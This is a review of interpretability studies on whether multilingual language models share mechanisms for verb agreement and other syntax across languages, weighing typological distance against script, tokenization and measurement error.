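The evidence that transfer is higher within a language family is mixed. Transfer within a family was significantly higher than transfer to all languages in 7 of 12 comparisons for number agreement, 6 of 12 for gender agreement and none of 12 for the filler–gap sentences. The filler–gap result is weak evidence against an effect of family, because no family has more than three languages in that test.

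Boguraev and colleagues also grouped languages by their patterns of transfer and measured how well the groups matched language families, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score below 0 means languages were on average closer to another family than to their own. Scores were below 0 in 15 of the 36 combinations, and the highest was 0.54.

### Transfer falls with typological distance

Typological distance was a more consistent predictor. Boguraev and colleagues measured it as the cosine distance between the languages' lang2vec syntactic vectors, then regressed transfer on this distance. The table gives the coefficient at each position where they made the swap.

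| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 (*the man*) | −0.56 (*near*) | −0.43 (*the cabinet*) |
| Gender agreement | −0.46 (*James*) | −0.32 (*lied*) | −0.50 (*because*) |
| Filler–gap dependency | −0.54 (*what*) | −0.78 (*she*) | −1.04 (*saw*) |

Every coefficient is negative and significant at the 0.001 level. A coefficient of −0.58 means that the odds score falls by 0.58 when the distance between two languages increases by one standard deviation. Because the score is a logarithm, a drop of 0.58 means the swap shifts the balance between the two words by a factor about 44% smaller. The reduction is about 27% for the weakest coefficient and 65% for the strongest.

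The regression helps separate typology from resource level by giving each source language, each target language and each model its own baseline. If directions learned in English work well everywhere because the model was trained on so much English, most of that advantage goes into the baseline for English rather than the effect of distance. But the baselines can't account for properties of a language pair, such as shared vocabulary or common ancestry.

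The strongest coefficient, −1.04, is also one of the least reliable because it is based on only five languages. Boguraev and colleagues left out German and Dutch at that position because both languages put the verb at the end of these clauses.

The paper describes the regression as covering each pair of training and test languages. If that includes pairing each language with itself, at a distance of 0, the coefficients partly reflect the fact that a direction works best in the language it came from. This would affect the filler–gap results most, because swaps there had much larger effects within a language than across languages. Rerunning the regression on only pairs of different languages would show how much the same-language pairs affect the coefficients.

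The statistical significance is probably also overstated, because pairs that share a language are not independent. In a similar experiment on verb agreement, Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, changed grammatical preferences across languages but found no reliable trend with distance after accounting for this dependence.

### Does distance matter more in larger models?

Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more because of their limited capacity. They found no significant effect of model size on the overall amount of transfer, but they did find that the effect of distance depends on model size.

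For gender agreement at the verb, the coefficient for distance is −0.32 and its interaction with model size is −0.16. The effect of distance is therefore −0.32 − 0.16 = −0.48 in a model one standard deviation larger than average, and −0.32 + 0.16 = −0.16 in a model one standard deviation smaller. Transfer falls more steeply with distance in larger models, possibly because they have room for separate representations of distant languages.

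The interaction was significant at only three of the nine positions, all in the two agreement tests. Two models had about 1 billion parameters and two had about 3 billion, so the effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. Extrapolating from this to current commercial models, which are far larger, would be risky.

### Central languages give and receive more

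The last experiment tested whether the amount of training text determines which languages supply mechanisms and which reuse them. The idea came from Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), who applied the same method to seven English filler–gap constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. Directions from common constructions, such as "I wonder what the lion ate", tended to work in rarer ones, and the rare constructions were mostly recipients of this transfer rather than sources. Boguraev et al. suggested that the model sees too few examples of a rare construction to develop a separate mechanism, so it reuses one from a similar, more common construction.

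If languages behaved the same way, English would mainly be a source of transfer, and languages with less text would mainly be recipients. To test this, Boguraev and colleagues treated the languages as a network, with an arrow from one language to another whenever transfer exceeded a threshold. They counted each language's outgoing and incoming arrows at many thresholds and combined the counts into one score for outgoing transfer and one for incoming transfer. A language's hub score is the average of the two. They did this only for mGPT because the other three models don't have public training data.

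| Correlation | Number agreement (12 languages) | Gender agreement (13) | Filler–gap (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving with receiving | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score with typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score with amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Giving with amount of training text | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Receiving with amount of training text | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |

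Languages that transferred more to others also tended to receive more. These hubs were typically the central languages, meaning those closest on average to the others in the test. Training text was only weakly related to hub scores for number agreement and the filler–gap sentences.

Gender agreement is an exception because the amount of text also correlates strongly with the hub score (0.72). It is also the only test that includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean. If those three are far from the European languages and the mechanism transfers poorly to and from them, they could produce most of the 0.85 correlation with centrality by themselves.

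The samples are too small to show that centrality matters more than the amount of training text. With seven languages, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.20 runs from about −0.65 to 0.83. Boguraev and colleagues call these results suggestive. They measured training text by counting documents in mGPT's main web collection, which is approximate because documents vary in length.

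The hub pattern is roughly what the regression predicts, so it does not separately confirm that typology matters. The distance from English to Italian is the same as from Italian to English, so if transfer falls with distance, a language close to many others should be both a better source and a better target of transfer.

Studies of task performance found a different pattern. In *Donors and Recipients*, fine-tuning on Hindi or Bengali helped other languages about as much as fine-tuning on most languages did, but Hindi and Bengali gained less from training in other languages. Spanish and Italian gained more than would be expected from how much they helped other languages. These results are compatible with the hubs, because a gain on a task also depends on how much room the model has to improve in that language.

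### Grammar or word translation?

The sentence templates in different languages are close translations of each other, so another explanation is possible. A direction might separate *man* from *men*, and the Italian words for them, without representing number in general. Models do learn links between translated words. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had multilingual BERT complete sentences that asked for the translation of an English word. Its first guess was correct 45% of the time across eleven languages.

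Boguraev and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation. First, the directions still work with new labels. For number agreement, a direction trained to switch *is* to *are* also affected *has* and *have*, and their equivalents in other languages. Transfer exceeded the random-label control in all 12 combinations of model and position, which is good evidence that the direction is not limited to translations of *is* and *are*.

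The result is much weaker for the filler–gap sentences, where transfer with new labels significantly exceeded the random-label control in only 4 of 12 combinations. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to the small number of languages and to their scoring method, which measures transfer as a share of the effect within a language. That effect is unusually large for these sentences, so the share is small.

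Changing the labels also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so it doesn't rule out a direction tied to words like *man* and *men*. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, ran a stricter test on English filler–gap sentences, using entirely different vocabulary and a different sentence template in the test set. Directions found by distributed alignment search failed to generalize, while replacing a component's complete activations gave consistent results. This suggests that the learned directions reflected features of the training sentences. A multilingual version of this test, with unrelated vocabulary in the source and target languages, would address the translation explanation much more directly.

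The other argument, which is less convincing, is that transfer depends on typological distance and should not if the directions only captured translations. Related languages share many words and word pieces, so links between their translations could also be stronger. When Gonen and colleagues gave multilingual BERT a word and its translation and prompted it to name the translation's language, its errors were mostly between languages from the same family. Boguraev and colleagues themselves report that typological distance correlates with the share of related words and with token overlap.

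*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) gives better support for an abstract representation of number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a number direction in Google's Gemma 2B using English sentences, then added or subtracted it while the model processed Spanish. This switched the predicted Spanish verb between singular and plural. They built the Spanish sentences separately instead of translating the English ones. They took the direction from the main pattern of variation in the activations rather than training it to change the output, so it could not have overfitted in the way Kumon and Yanaka describe. However, the experiment covers only two fairly similar languages, so it can't show whether the distance between languages matters.

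For gender agreement, the shared direction may have little to do with grammar. Both *he* and *she* are grammatical after "James lied because", since *she* could refer to someone else, so choosing between them depends on knowing that James is usually a man's name. A direction that encodes whether a person is male or female would be enough, and it could work in Chinese or Japanese even if their grammar shared nothing with English. Number agreement therefore provides the clearest evidence for a shared grammatical mechanism, and the filler–gap result still needs a test with new vocabulary.

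### Other limits

All the sentences come from templates, which keeps the pairs closely matched but makes them simpler and more uniform than ordinary text. Eleven of the fifteen languages are European, and nearly all have plenty of text available. The sample includes no African language, Arabic, Hindi or Turkish, so it provides little evidence about languages like Swahili, where refusals are most likely to fail. Typological distance also varies less within Europe than across the world, so a wider sample could show either a stronger relationship or one that levels off among distant languages.

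Each swap uses a single direction for each feature, which suits a choice between two values. Besides singular and plural, Arabic has a third number, the dual, for exactly two things. Boguraev and colleagues point out that a direction learned in English might therefore work less well in Arabic. Their method could detect the weaker transfer, but it would not show how the model represents the dual.

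The swaps also show where information is and that it affects the output, but not which components put it there. Kumon and Yanaka note that different attention heads can produce similar activations. English and Italian could therefore share a number direction even if the model used separate heads to write it for each language.

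## When languages use the same attention heads for verb agreement

Gidi and colleagues looked for the attention heads that handle verb agreement in 29 languages. They built their study around a single typological feature, overt agreement between subject and verb, which is a narrower predictor than overall typological distance. Boguraev and colleagues used overall distance in their regression but describe it as coarse, and they had too little data to test individual features.

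In the present tense, 24 of the 29 languages have overt agreement, including Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Finnish and Turkish. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have none. English is in between, with only its third-person *-s*. The study covers six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching is a causal intervention in which researchers copy a component's output from one run of a model into another. It replaces the whole output, unlike the swaps along a single direction. In this study, every prompt asks for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He…". For the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put"), a pair of prompts differs only in the pronoun:

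- **Clean prompt:** "Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Tú met…" ("you put"), which needs the ending *-es*.
- **Corrupted prompt:** "Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Yo met…" ("I put"), which needs the ending *-o*.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record its scores for *-es* and *-o*.
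3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with the saved output.
4. Measure how far the scores have moved toward *-es*, then repeat for every other head.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an output from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the output to keep the answer. Gidi and colleagues used each pair of prompts in both directions, so in effect they ran both tests.

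### Two ways to score a head

Gidi and colleagues scored each head in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the model's score for the correct form:

target-logit recovery = score for *-es* after patching − score for *-es* before patching

Minimal-pair recovery uses the gap between the two forms, which is the score for *-es* minus the score for *-o*:

minimal-pair recovery = (gap after patching − gap in corrupted run) / (gap in clean run − gap in corrupted run)

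The score is 0 if patching leaves the gap unchanged and 1 if patching restores it completely. The table gives invented scores for two heads, A and B.

| Run | Score for *-es* | Score for *-o* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Corrupted, with head A patched | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with head B patched | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Both heads raise the score for *-es* by 2, so they have the same target-logit recovery. But minimal-pair recovery is (−2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.25 for head A and 0 for head B. Only head A helps the model choose between the two endings. Head B makes both more likely, perhaps because it signals that a Spanish verb ending comes next.

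Minimal-pair recovery doesn't work for Swedish, where "I speak" and "you speak" are *jag talar* and *du talar*. Both prompts take the same verb form, so there is no gap to restore. Target-logit recovery still works, because patching can change the model's logit for *talar*. Gidi and colleagues therefore used it for comparisons that include languages without agreement. Where both measures are possible, minimal-pair recovery is closer to the recommendation in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) to use the difference between two scores, partly because this difference can reveal components that work against the correct answer.

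### From single heads to a map for each language

Averaging a head's scores over 50 prompts gives one number per head, and the numbers for all the heads form a map of the model. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its map for Spanish has 1,024 entries. Gidi and colleagues made a separate map for each language, model and change of subject, such as "I" to "you". They then correlated the maps of pairs of languages within the same model. They did not match heads across models, because a head in Gemma has no particular relation to the head in the same position in Llama.

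Before calculating the correlation, the researchers dropped the minus signs from the heads' scores, since they wanted to know where the important heads are, not whether each one favors the correct verb form. Suppose a model has only four heads, with scores of 0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0.1 in one language and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in another. The correlation is 0.93 without the signs and 0.66 with them. The second head works against the correct form in one language and for it in the other, but its scores look similar once the signs are dropped. A high correlation therefore shows that the same heads matter in both languages, but not that they have the same effect.

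Among the 24 languages with verb agreement, the average correlation was 0.59 when measured by minimal-pair recovery. It was lowest (0.50) for patching "they" to "we" and highest (0.69) for patching "I" to "you". Individual comparisons varied widely (standard deviation 0.32), but the similarity was not limited to a few closely related languages.

With target-logit recovery, the maps were less similar and varied more. The difference must come from subtracting the score for the wrong form in the minimal-pair formula, because the formula's denominator is the same for every head in a map and doesn't affect the correlation. The subtraction removes heads like B, so languages seem to share the heads that choose between verb forms more than the heads that make a form likely for other reasons.

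The choice of correlation also affects the results. Gidi and colleagues report that rank correlation was much noisier, and that they chose ordinary correlation partly because it separated strong from weak overlap most clearly. The noise isn't surprising, since ranking gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter. But choosing a measure because it gives a clear separation could make the separation look cleaner than it is.

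Languages seem to develop shared attention heads during training. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, the maps generally became more similar between step 1,000 and step 300,000. Gidi and colleagues compared five models before and after fine-tuning to follow instructions and found no consistent change. Sharing was not consistently higher or lower in larger models.

### English shares heads when its verb changes

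The table shows the four changes of subject in the study. Spanish needs a new verb form for all of them, English for two and Swedish for none.

| Change of subject | Spanish | English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you | *hablo* / *hablas* | *speak* / *speak* | *talar* / *talar* |
| I / he or she | *hablo* / *habla* | *speak* / *speaks* | *talar* / *talar* |
| he or she / they | *habla* / *hablan* | *speaks* / *speak* | *talar* / *talar* |
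| we / they | *hablamos* / *hablan* | *speak* / *speak* | *talar* / *talar* |

With target-logit recovery, pairs of languages that both have agreement had much more similar maps than pairs in which only one does. This held in every model family. The four languages without agreement had maps that also differed a fair amount from one another, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related.

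English became more similar to the agreeing languages when the change of subject involved the third person singular. This happened in all six models, though the effect was small in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Among the 24 agreeing languages, the average minimal-pair correlation was 0.59 both for the two changes that alter the English verb and for the two that don't, so the effect probably doesn't arise because models share more attention heads for those subjects in every language.

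Languages therefore seem to share heads when their sentences require the same operation, in this case choosing a verb form to match the subject. But weak signals could produce part of this pattern. When the verb stays the same, both prompts have the same correct answer, so patching has little to restore and the map may be mostly noise, which would lower its correlation with every other map. The low similarity between the Swedish and Spanish maps is weak evidence that the model uses separate heads for Swedish, since Swedish may not require the heads that handle agreement. Researchers could estimate the noise by making two Swedish maps from different sets of verbs and correlating them.

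### Why one relevant feature can predict more than overall distance

An overall distance between languages can't explain the shift in English. The distance between English and Spanish is the same whether the subject is "you" or "she", so it predicts the same amount of sharing for both.

It would also give a misleading prediction for Swedish, which shares much of its grammar with other Germanic languages such as English, German and Icelandic. Rosenkvist (2011), in *Verb Raising and Referential Null Subjects in Övdalian*, describes Icelandic and Faroese, two of Swedish's closest relatives, as rich in agreement, in contrast to Swedish and Danish. Verb agreement therefore groups Icelandic with Spanish and Turkish, and Swedish with Chinese.

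Overall distances miss such differences because they average over many features. Grambank's feature GB089 records whether a verb can have a suffix that marks its subject when there is no object, and a separate feature covers verbs that have an object. Two languages that differed on just these two of Grambank's 195 features would have a Hamming distance of only 2/195, or about 0.01, even though one has verb agreement and the other doesn't.

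A predictor based on the relevant feature alone would separate them. Siewierska classifies 378 languages by this feature in *Verbal Person Marking* and finds that 82 mark no person on the verb. But a single value for each language is too coarse for English. Grambank lists English as marking the subject because of the *-s* in *he eats*, which puts English in the same category as Spanish whatever the subject is. A better predictor would be whether a particular change of subject requires a different verb form, which researchers can check in a conjugation table before they run the model.

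Overall similarity may still matter among languages that all have agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 57 languages in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. For each language, they found the 1% of neurons whose activity differed most between sentences with correct and incorrect number agreement on the verb. Languages with more similar syntax shared more of these neurons (rank correlation 0.46). The presence of agreement can't explain this result, because every language tested has it.

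The two studies plausibly suggest that the specific feature determines whether there is an agreement mechanism to share, while overall similarity affects how much of it languages share. Neither study tests this directly. A direct test would require a regression with both predictors on languages with and without agreement. Common ancestry could also account for much of the effect of overall similarity, since Czech and Serbo-Croatian had the greatest overlap of any pair in the larger set of 90 languages, at 72%.

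Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the neurons for agreement in English overlapped by about 10% with those in Russian but only 2% with those in Chinese. They suggest that English and Russian overlap more because their syntax is more similar. However, the Chinese sentences tested different kinds of agreement. Some tested whether a pronoun matched the person it referred to, and others tested whether a noun had the right classifier, a word that Chinese puts between a number and a noun. The low overlap could therefore be due to the different kinds of agreement as much as to the greater distance between the languages.

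### What the shared heads do

Patching shows which heads matter but not what information they use. For each comparison, Gidi and colleagues therefore measured how much attention each of the 20 most important heads gave to different parts of the prompt at the point where the model predicts the ending.

| Heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with agreement, minimal-pair recovery | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
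| Languages with agreement, target-logit recovery | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Languages without agreement, target-logit recovery | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The pronoun's higher share makes sense because the pronoun determines the verb ending in languages with agreement. In languages without agreement, the heads attend more to the infinitive, although its share is still small. A Chinese verb has the same form in the answer as in the question, so copying it would be enough.

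When the same head was among the top 20 in two languages with verb agreement, its attention pattern was similar in both. The average similarity was about 0.93 with either recovery measure. High similarity is easy to get here, because each pattern consists of only three shares of attention and most of it goes to the rest of the prompt. Even the average patterns for languages with and without agreement, in the last two rows of the table, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A comparison between different heads would show how much similarity to expect by default. The difference in attention to the pronoun is probably better evidence that these heads carry information about the subject.

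### Shared heads and separate endings

Earlier studies of circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behavior, help explain why sharing is only partial. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced agreement in Gemma 2B using sentences with words between the subject and the verb. The same head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both English and Spanish. It wrote the number direction, which neurons in later feed-forward networks then used to determine the verb form. One of those neurons favored *are* and *were* when its activation was positive and *is* and *has* when it was negative, and it had the same effect on the Spanish verbs tested.

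The two circuits differed in the feed-forward network in layer 17, which contributed much more in Spanish, where it included neurons specific to languages other than English. So the model used the same head to carry the subject's number to the verb, but partly different neurons to produce the verb form. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found a single head with this role in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, though in a different position in each.

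Zhang and colleagues found a similar division between English and Chinese. They measured how often each head in BLOOM-560M was active when the model named the recipient, a task that works the same way in both languages. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72. Within English, the correlation between this task and an unrelated one was 0.48, so heads that are active in many tasks don't fully explain the overlap between the languages. A similar control would help interpret the 0.59 for agreement, although the two studies measured the importance of heads differently.

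In the past-tense task, only English needs a verb ending. Two heads in layer 19 of a small Qwen model favored past-tense words, and one of them was often active in English but rarely in Chinese. Removing the last few feed-forward networks lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the English past form over the present from 97% to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the correct verb was the model's top answer about 25% of the time before the removal and 24% after. The Chinese result is weaker evidence because the model already did poorly, but the contrast fits the idea that English adds components to a largely shared circuit.

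Studies of individual neurons found less sharing. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) gave a model a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars…" and changed one neuron to the value it would have had with "doctors". They tested English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each language. In the model XGLM, languages shared more of these neurons than expected by chance, but most were specific to one language. Multilingual BERT had little significant overlap, even though the same layers mattered in each language.

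*Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax* does report significant overlap in multilingual BERT across English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian. That study looked for neurons that respond to number agreement, not neurons that affect the verb, which may explain the different result.

Studies of neurons and studies of heads probably disagree partly because the components differ in size. Two languages can depend on the same layer without using the same neurons in it. A head is also much larger than a neuron, so it could carry information for two languages in different forms. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction in English that also worked in Spanish, which is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation between maps.

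### Conjugation prompts and ordinary sentences

Gidi and colleagues' prompts resemble grammar textbook exercises. A model could answer them partly from conjugation tables in its training data, using heads that do little in ordinary sentences. The prompts also have nearly the same structure in every language, which could make the maps more alike. They always include the pronoun, although Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave it out. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results on full sentences reduce this concern for English and Spanish, but not for the other 27 languages.

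The maps also leave out the feed-forward networks, where the studies of Spanish verbs and the English past tense found many of the differences between languages. The average correlation of 0.59 therefore measures only how similarly the models move information about the subject. Their complete mechanisms could be less alike.

Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and they dropped a language from a model's results if fewer than 50 prompts remained. This removed Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh from every model's results. Keeping only correct answers makes the maps easier to interpret, but the maps can't show what happens when a model fails in a language it knows poorly. The filter also removed verbs whose two forms differed anywhere before the last token. Swahili marks the subject with a prefix, so the filter would exclude most Swahili verbs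 even in a model that conjugates them correctly.

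## Is it typology, or data, tokens and measurement error?

Languages that are far from English in grammar usually differ from it in other ways too. Most have less text on the web, many use another script, and tokenizers split their words into more pieces. Each of these could weaken transfer by itself, so a correlation with typological distance doesn't show that grammar is the cause.

### Distance, script and tokens overlap

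*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 languages by their syntactic distance from English. Script closely follows distance in this list. Seven of the nine closest languages use the Latin alphabet, compared with only one of the six most distant (Turkish).

Script also affects how much a model learns from a given amount of text. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*). A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, which helps offset the extra bytes, but a single written unit in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, can combine several three-byte characters. Many tokenizers build their tokens from bytes, so scripts with less training text are often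 split into shorter fragments, and the same training budget covers less content.

Tokens per word are harder to control for because they depend partly on grammar. Swahili's long verbs, for example, increase the number. A study that holds tokens per word constant may therefore remove part of the effect of grammar along with the effect of the tokenizer. Script and the amount of text don't have this problem, since neither depends on grammar.

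Researchers disagree about how much script matters. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how training on one language affects others, and found an average transfer score of −0.23 between languages that share a script and −0.39 between those that don't. Sharing a language family made less difference. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested models on local facts from around the world. A shared script was a better predictor of whether knowledge transferred than language or family. Supplying the key names in their original language helped most when the scripts differed, so part of the problem is probably recognizing a name in another spelling. That difficulty affects recall of facts, but it is less clear that it affects grammar.

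By contrast, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that similarity to the Arabic script did not help explain which languages gained from Arabic training. Those gains came largely from learning the answer format, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of script.

Serbian provides a natural experiment because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that the two versions shared no tokens after tokenization, but a model's internal representations of the same sentence in the two scripts had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. A paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54, so changing the script altered the representation no more than rewording did. A large model can evidently connect two scripts when the language is the same.

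### A probe that fails in distant languages

The measurement can also get worse with distance. Rahbar found this in a study of verb agreement in 17 languages, using XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect agreement from the middle-layer activations at the verb, then tested it on the 16 other languages, which gives 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs.

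Transfer fell with syntactic distance (correlation −0.66). But four of the probes did no better than guessing (50%) even in their own language, scoring 49.7% in Arabic, 49.3% in Turkish, 43.3% in Urdu and 37.5% in Hindi. These are four of the five languages with the greatest average distance from the others. Across all 17 languages, a probe's accuracy in its own language also fell with that average distance, and the correlation was stronger (−0.74) than the one for transfer.

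A probe that can't detect agreement errors in Turkish has nothing to transfer to Finnish, so its failure in Finnish isn't evidence about whether the model handles agreement the same way in both languages. Rahbar therefore repeated the analysis without the four languages.

| | All 17 languages | Without the four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 272 | 156 |
| Correlation of transfer with distance | −0.66 | −0.47 |
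| Variation that distance explains | 43% | 22% |
| 95% interval for the correlation | −0.79 to −0.50 | −0.77 to 0.18 |

Removing the most distant languages narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even when every probe works, so we can't conclude that half of the relationship was measurement error. For a fair comparison, Rahbar looked for a set of four equally distant languages with working probes, but the sample did not contain one. The size of the true relationship remains unknown.

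The cause of the failures is unknown too. Nearly every probe had the same 180 training pairs. Basque had the fewest, 163, and is the second most distant language, yet its probe reached 75.5%. The model may have seen too little text in the four languages, or the tokenizer may split their verbs badly. The model may also represent agreement differently in them, which would be a real effect of typology. In that case, dropping those languages would remove the effect the study was looking for. The Hindi result may be an error. Its score is too far below 50% to be chance, and Rahbar suspects swapped labels or a wrongly located verb. Leaving out Hindi alone barely changes the results.

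### Steering works, but does it depend on distance?

Rahbar also ran a causal intervention called steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it processes a sentence. Rahbar took the direction from one language's probe and tested whether it strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences in another language. Random directions of the same size served as the baseline.

A language's own direction raised the log probability ratio of the correct to the incorrect sentence by 6.21 more than random directions did, which multiplies the ratio by about 500. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85, a factor of about 17, and beat the baseline in 223 of the 272 pairs. So steering works across languages, but less well than within one.

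Averaged over the other languages, the directions from all 17 probes beat the random-direction baseline, including the four that had failed in their own language. This is odd if a failed probe contains nothing useful. The random directions may be too easy to beat, because most of them point away from anything the model uses. Rahbar suggests using directions from probes trained on shuffled labels as a stricter baseline.

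The advantage over random directions seemed to shrink with distance, with a correlation of −0.22. Treating the 272 pairs as independent observations gives p = 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 of them. If Turkish responds poorly to every direction, for example, counting pairs treats that one fact as 16 separate observations. When Rahbar used languages as the unit of analysis, p rose to 0.155, which is not significant.

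### The Mantel test with three languages

Rahbar got the second figure from a Mantel test, which shuffles the languages instead of the pairs. Suppose, for example, that the distances are 0.1 between Spanish and Italian, 0.4 between Spanish and Turkish, and 0.5 between Italian and Turkish. If transfer for the same pairs is 90%, 60% and 40%, the correlation between distance and transfer is −0.99.

The test measures how often a correlation this strong would appear if the languages' names were unrelated to the transfer results. It keeps the distances fixed and reassigns the names in the transfer table in every possible way. If Italian and Turkish swap names, for example, the 60% recorded for Spanish and Turkish now counts for Spanish and Italian.

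| Names in the transfer table | Spanish–Italian (0.1) | Spanish–Turkish (0.4) | Italian–Turkish (0.5) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 60 | 40 | −0.99 |
| Spanish and Italian trade places | 90 | 40 | 60 | −0.80 |
| Italian and Turkish trade places | 60 | 90 | 40 | −0.13 |
| Spanish and Turkish trade places | 40 | 60 | 90 | 0.92 |
| All three move one place | 40 | 90 | 60 | 0.64 |
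| All three move the other way | 60 | 40 | 90 | 0.35 |

Only one of the six arrangements, the original, has a correlation as strong as −0.99, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest p-value this test can give with three languages, so even a perfect correlation would not be significant.

With three languages, shuffling the pairs would produce the same six arrangements as renaming the languages. The two methods differ when there are four or more languages. Four languages can be renamed in 24 ways, but their six pairs can be shuffled in 720 ways. Renaming keeps each language's results together, so if one language does badly with every partner, one language still does after renaming. Shuffling pairs scatters those results, which makes the real pattern look more unusual than it is. With 17 languages there are far too many arrangements to try, so Rahbar drew 10,000 at random.

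### What the study leaves standing

The fall in probe transfer with distance remains significant under the Mantel test. None of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as −0.66, and even the weaker correlation among the 13 remaining languages had p = 0.025. The study is therefore consistent with the claim that transfer falls with distance, but it undermines any estimate of how steeply and removes the evidence that steering follows the same trend. Seventeen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect of distance on steering, and the study covers only one model, one layer and one kind of agreement.

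A mixed-effects regression, such as the one Boguraev and colleagues used for their direction swaps, answers part of the problem by giving each language its own baselines:

transfer from i to j = average + β × distance(i, j) + source baseline(i) + target baseline(j) + error

The coefficient β then depends more on comparisons such as whether Turkish gains more from a close source language than from a distant one, so the direction-swap result is harder to dismiss than a plain correlation over pairs.

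The baselines can't capture properties of a pair, such as a shared script. They are also usually random effects, which the standard model assumes are unrelated to distance. Here they probably are related, since the languages that do badly are often the distant ones, so β can include some of their disadvantage. A separate fixed baseline for each language would avoid this. Baselines also can't correct for a failed probe. If a probe is at chance everywhere, its results will be flat even if distance has an effect.

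### Removing the shared tokens

Experiments can separate these causes more cleanly than statistics can. One approach changes only the tokens and keeps the grammar and text the same. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small generative models, each on English and one other language. A tokenizer normally gives the string *actor* the same number in English and in Spanish. In some models, they gave it a different number in each language, so nothing in the model's input showed that the strings matched. The token boundaries and frequencies stayed the same.

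They then fine-tuned each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the second language. The task has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Second language | All matching tokens shared | Only those with similar meanings | Only those with different meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
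| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared, even for Spanish and German. Accuracy in English hardly changed, so the models had not simply become worse. Similar grammar is therefore not enough for transfer in models of this size. The result fits the comparison of separately trained models, whose activations had a similar geometry but matched only after a rotation. A model may likewise learn similar representations for two languages with no shared tokens but never align them.

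Script can't explain the whole table, because Chinese and Arabic did better than Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet. For Chinese and Arabic, the useful shared tokens were often English words embedded in other text, and these few tokens were enough for accuracy above 60%. But the amount and quality of text may differ between the language pairs, so the order of the languages is weak evidence about grammar.

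Earlier experiments with bilingual encoders found that shared tokens made little difference, as Kallini and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the effect may depend on the type of model or how long it is trained.

### The same grammar with different tokens

The most direct test of grammar's effect uses two languages with the same grammar. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes an early version, in which the researchers cloned a language by duplicating the model's vocabulary. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to verb agreement.

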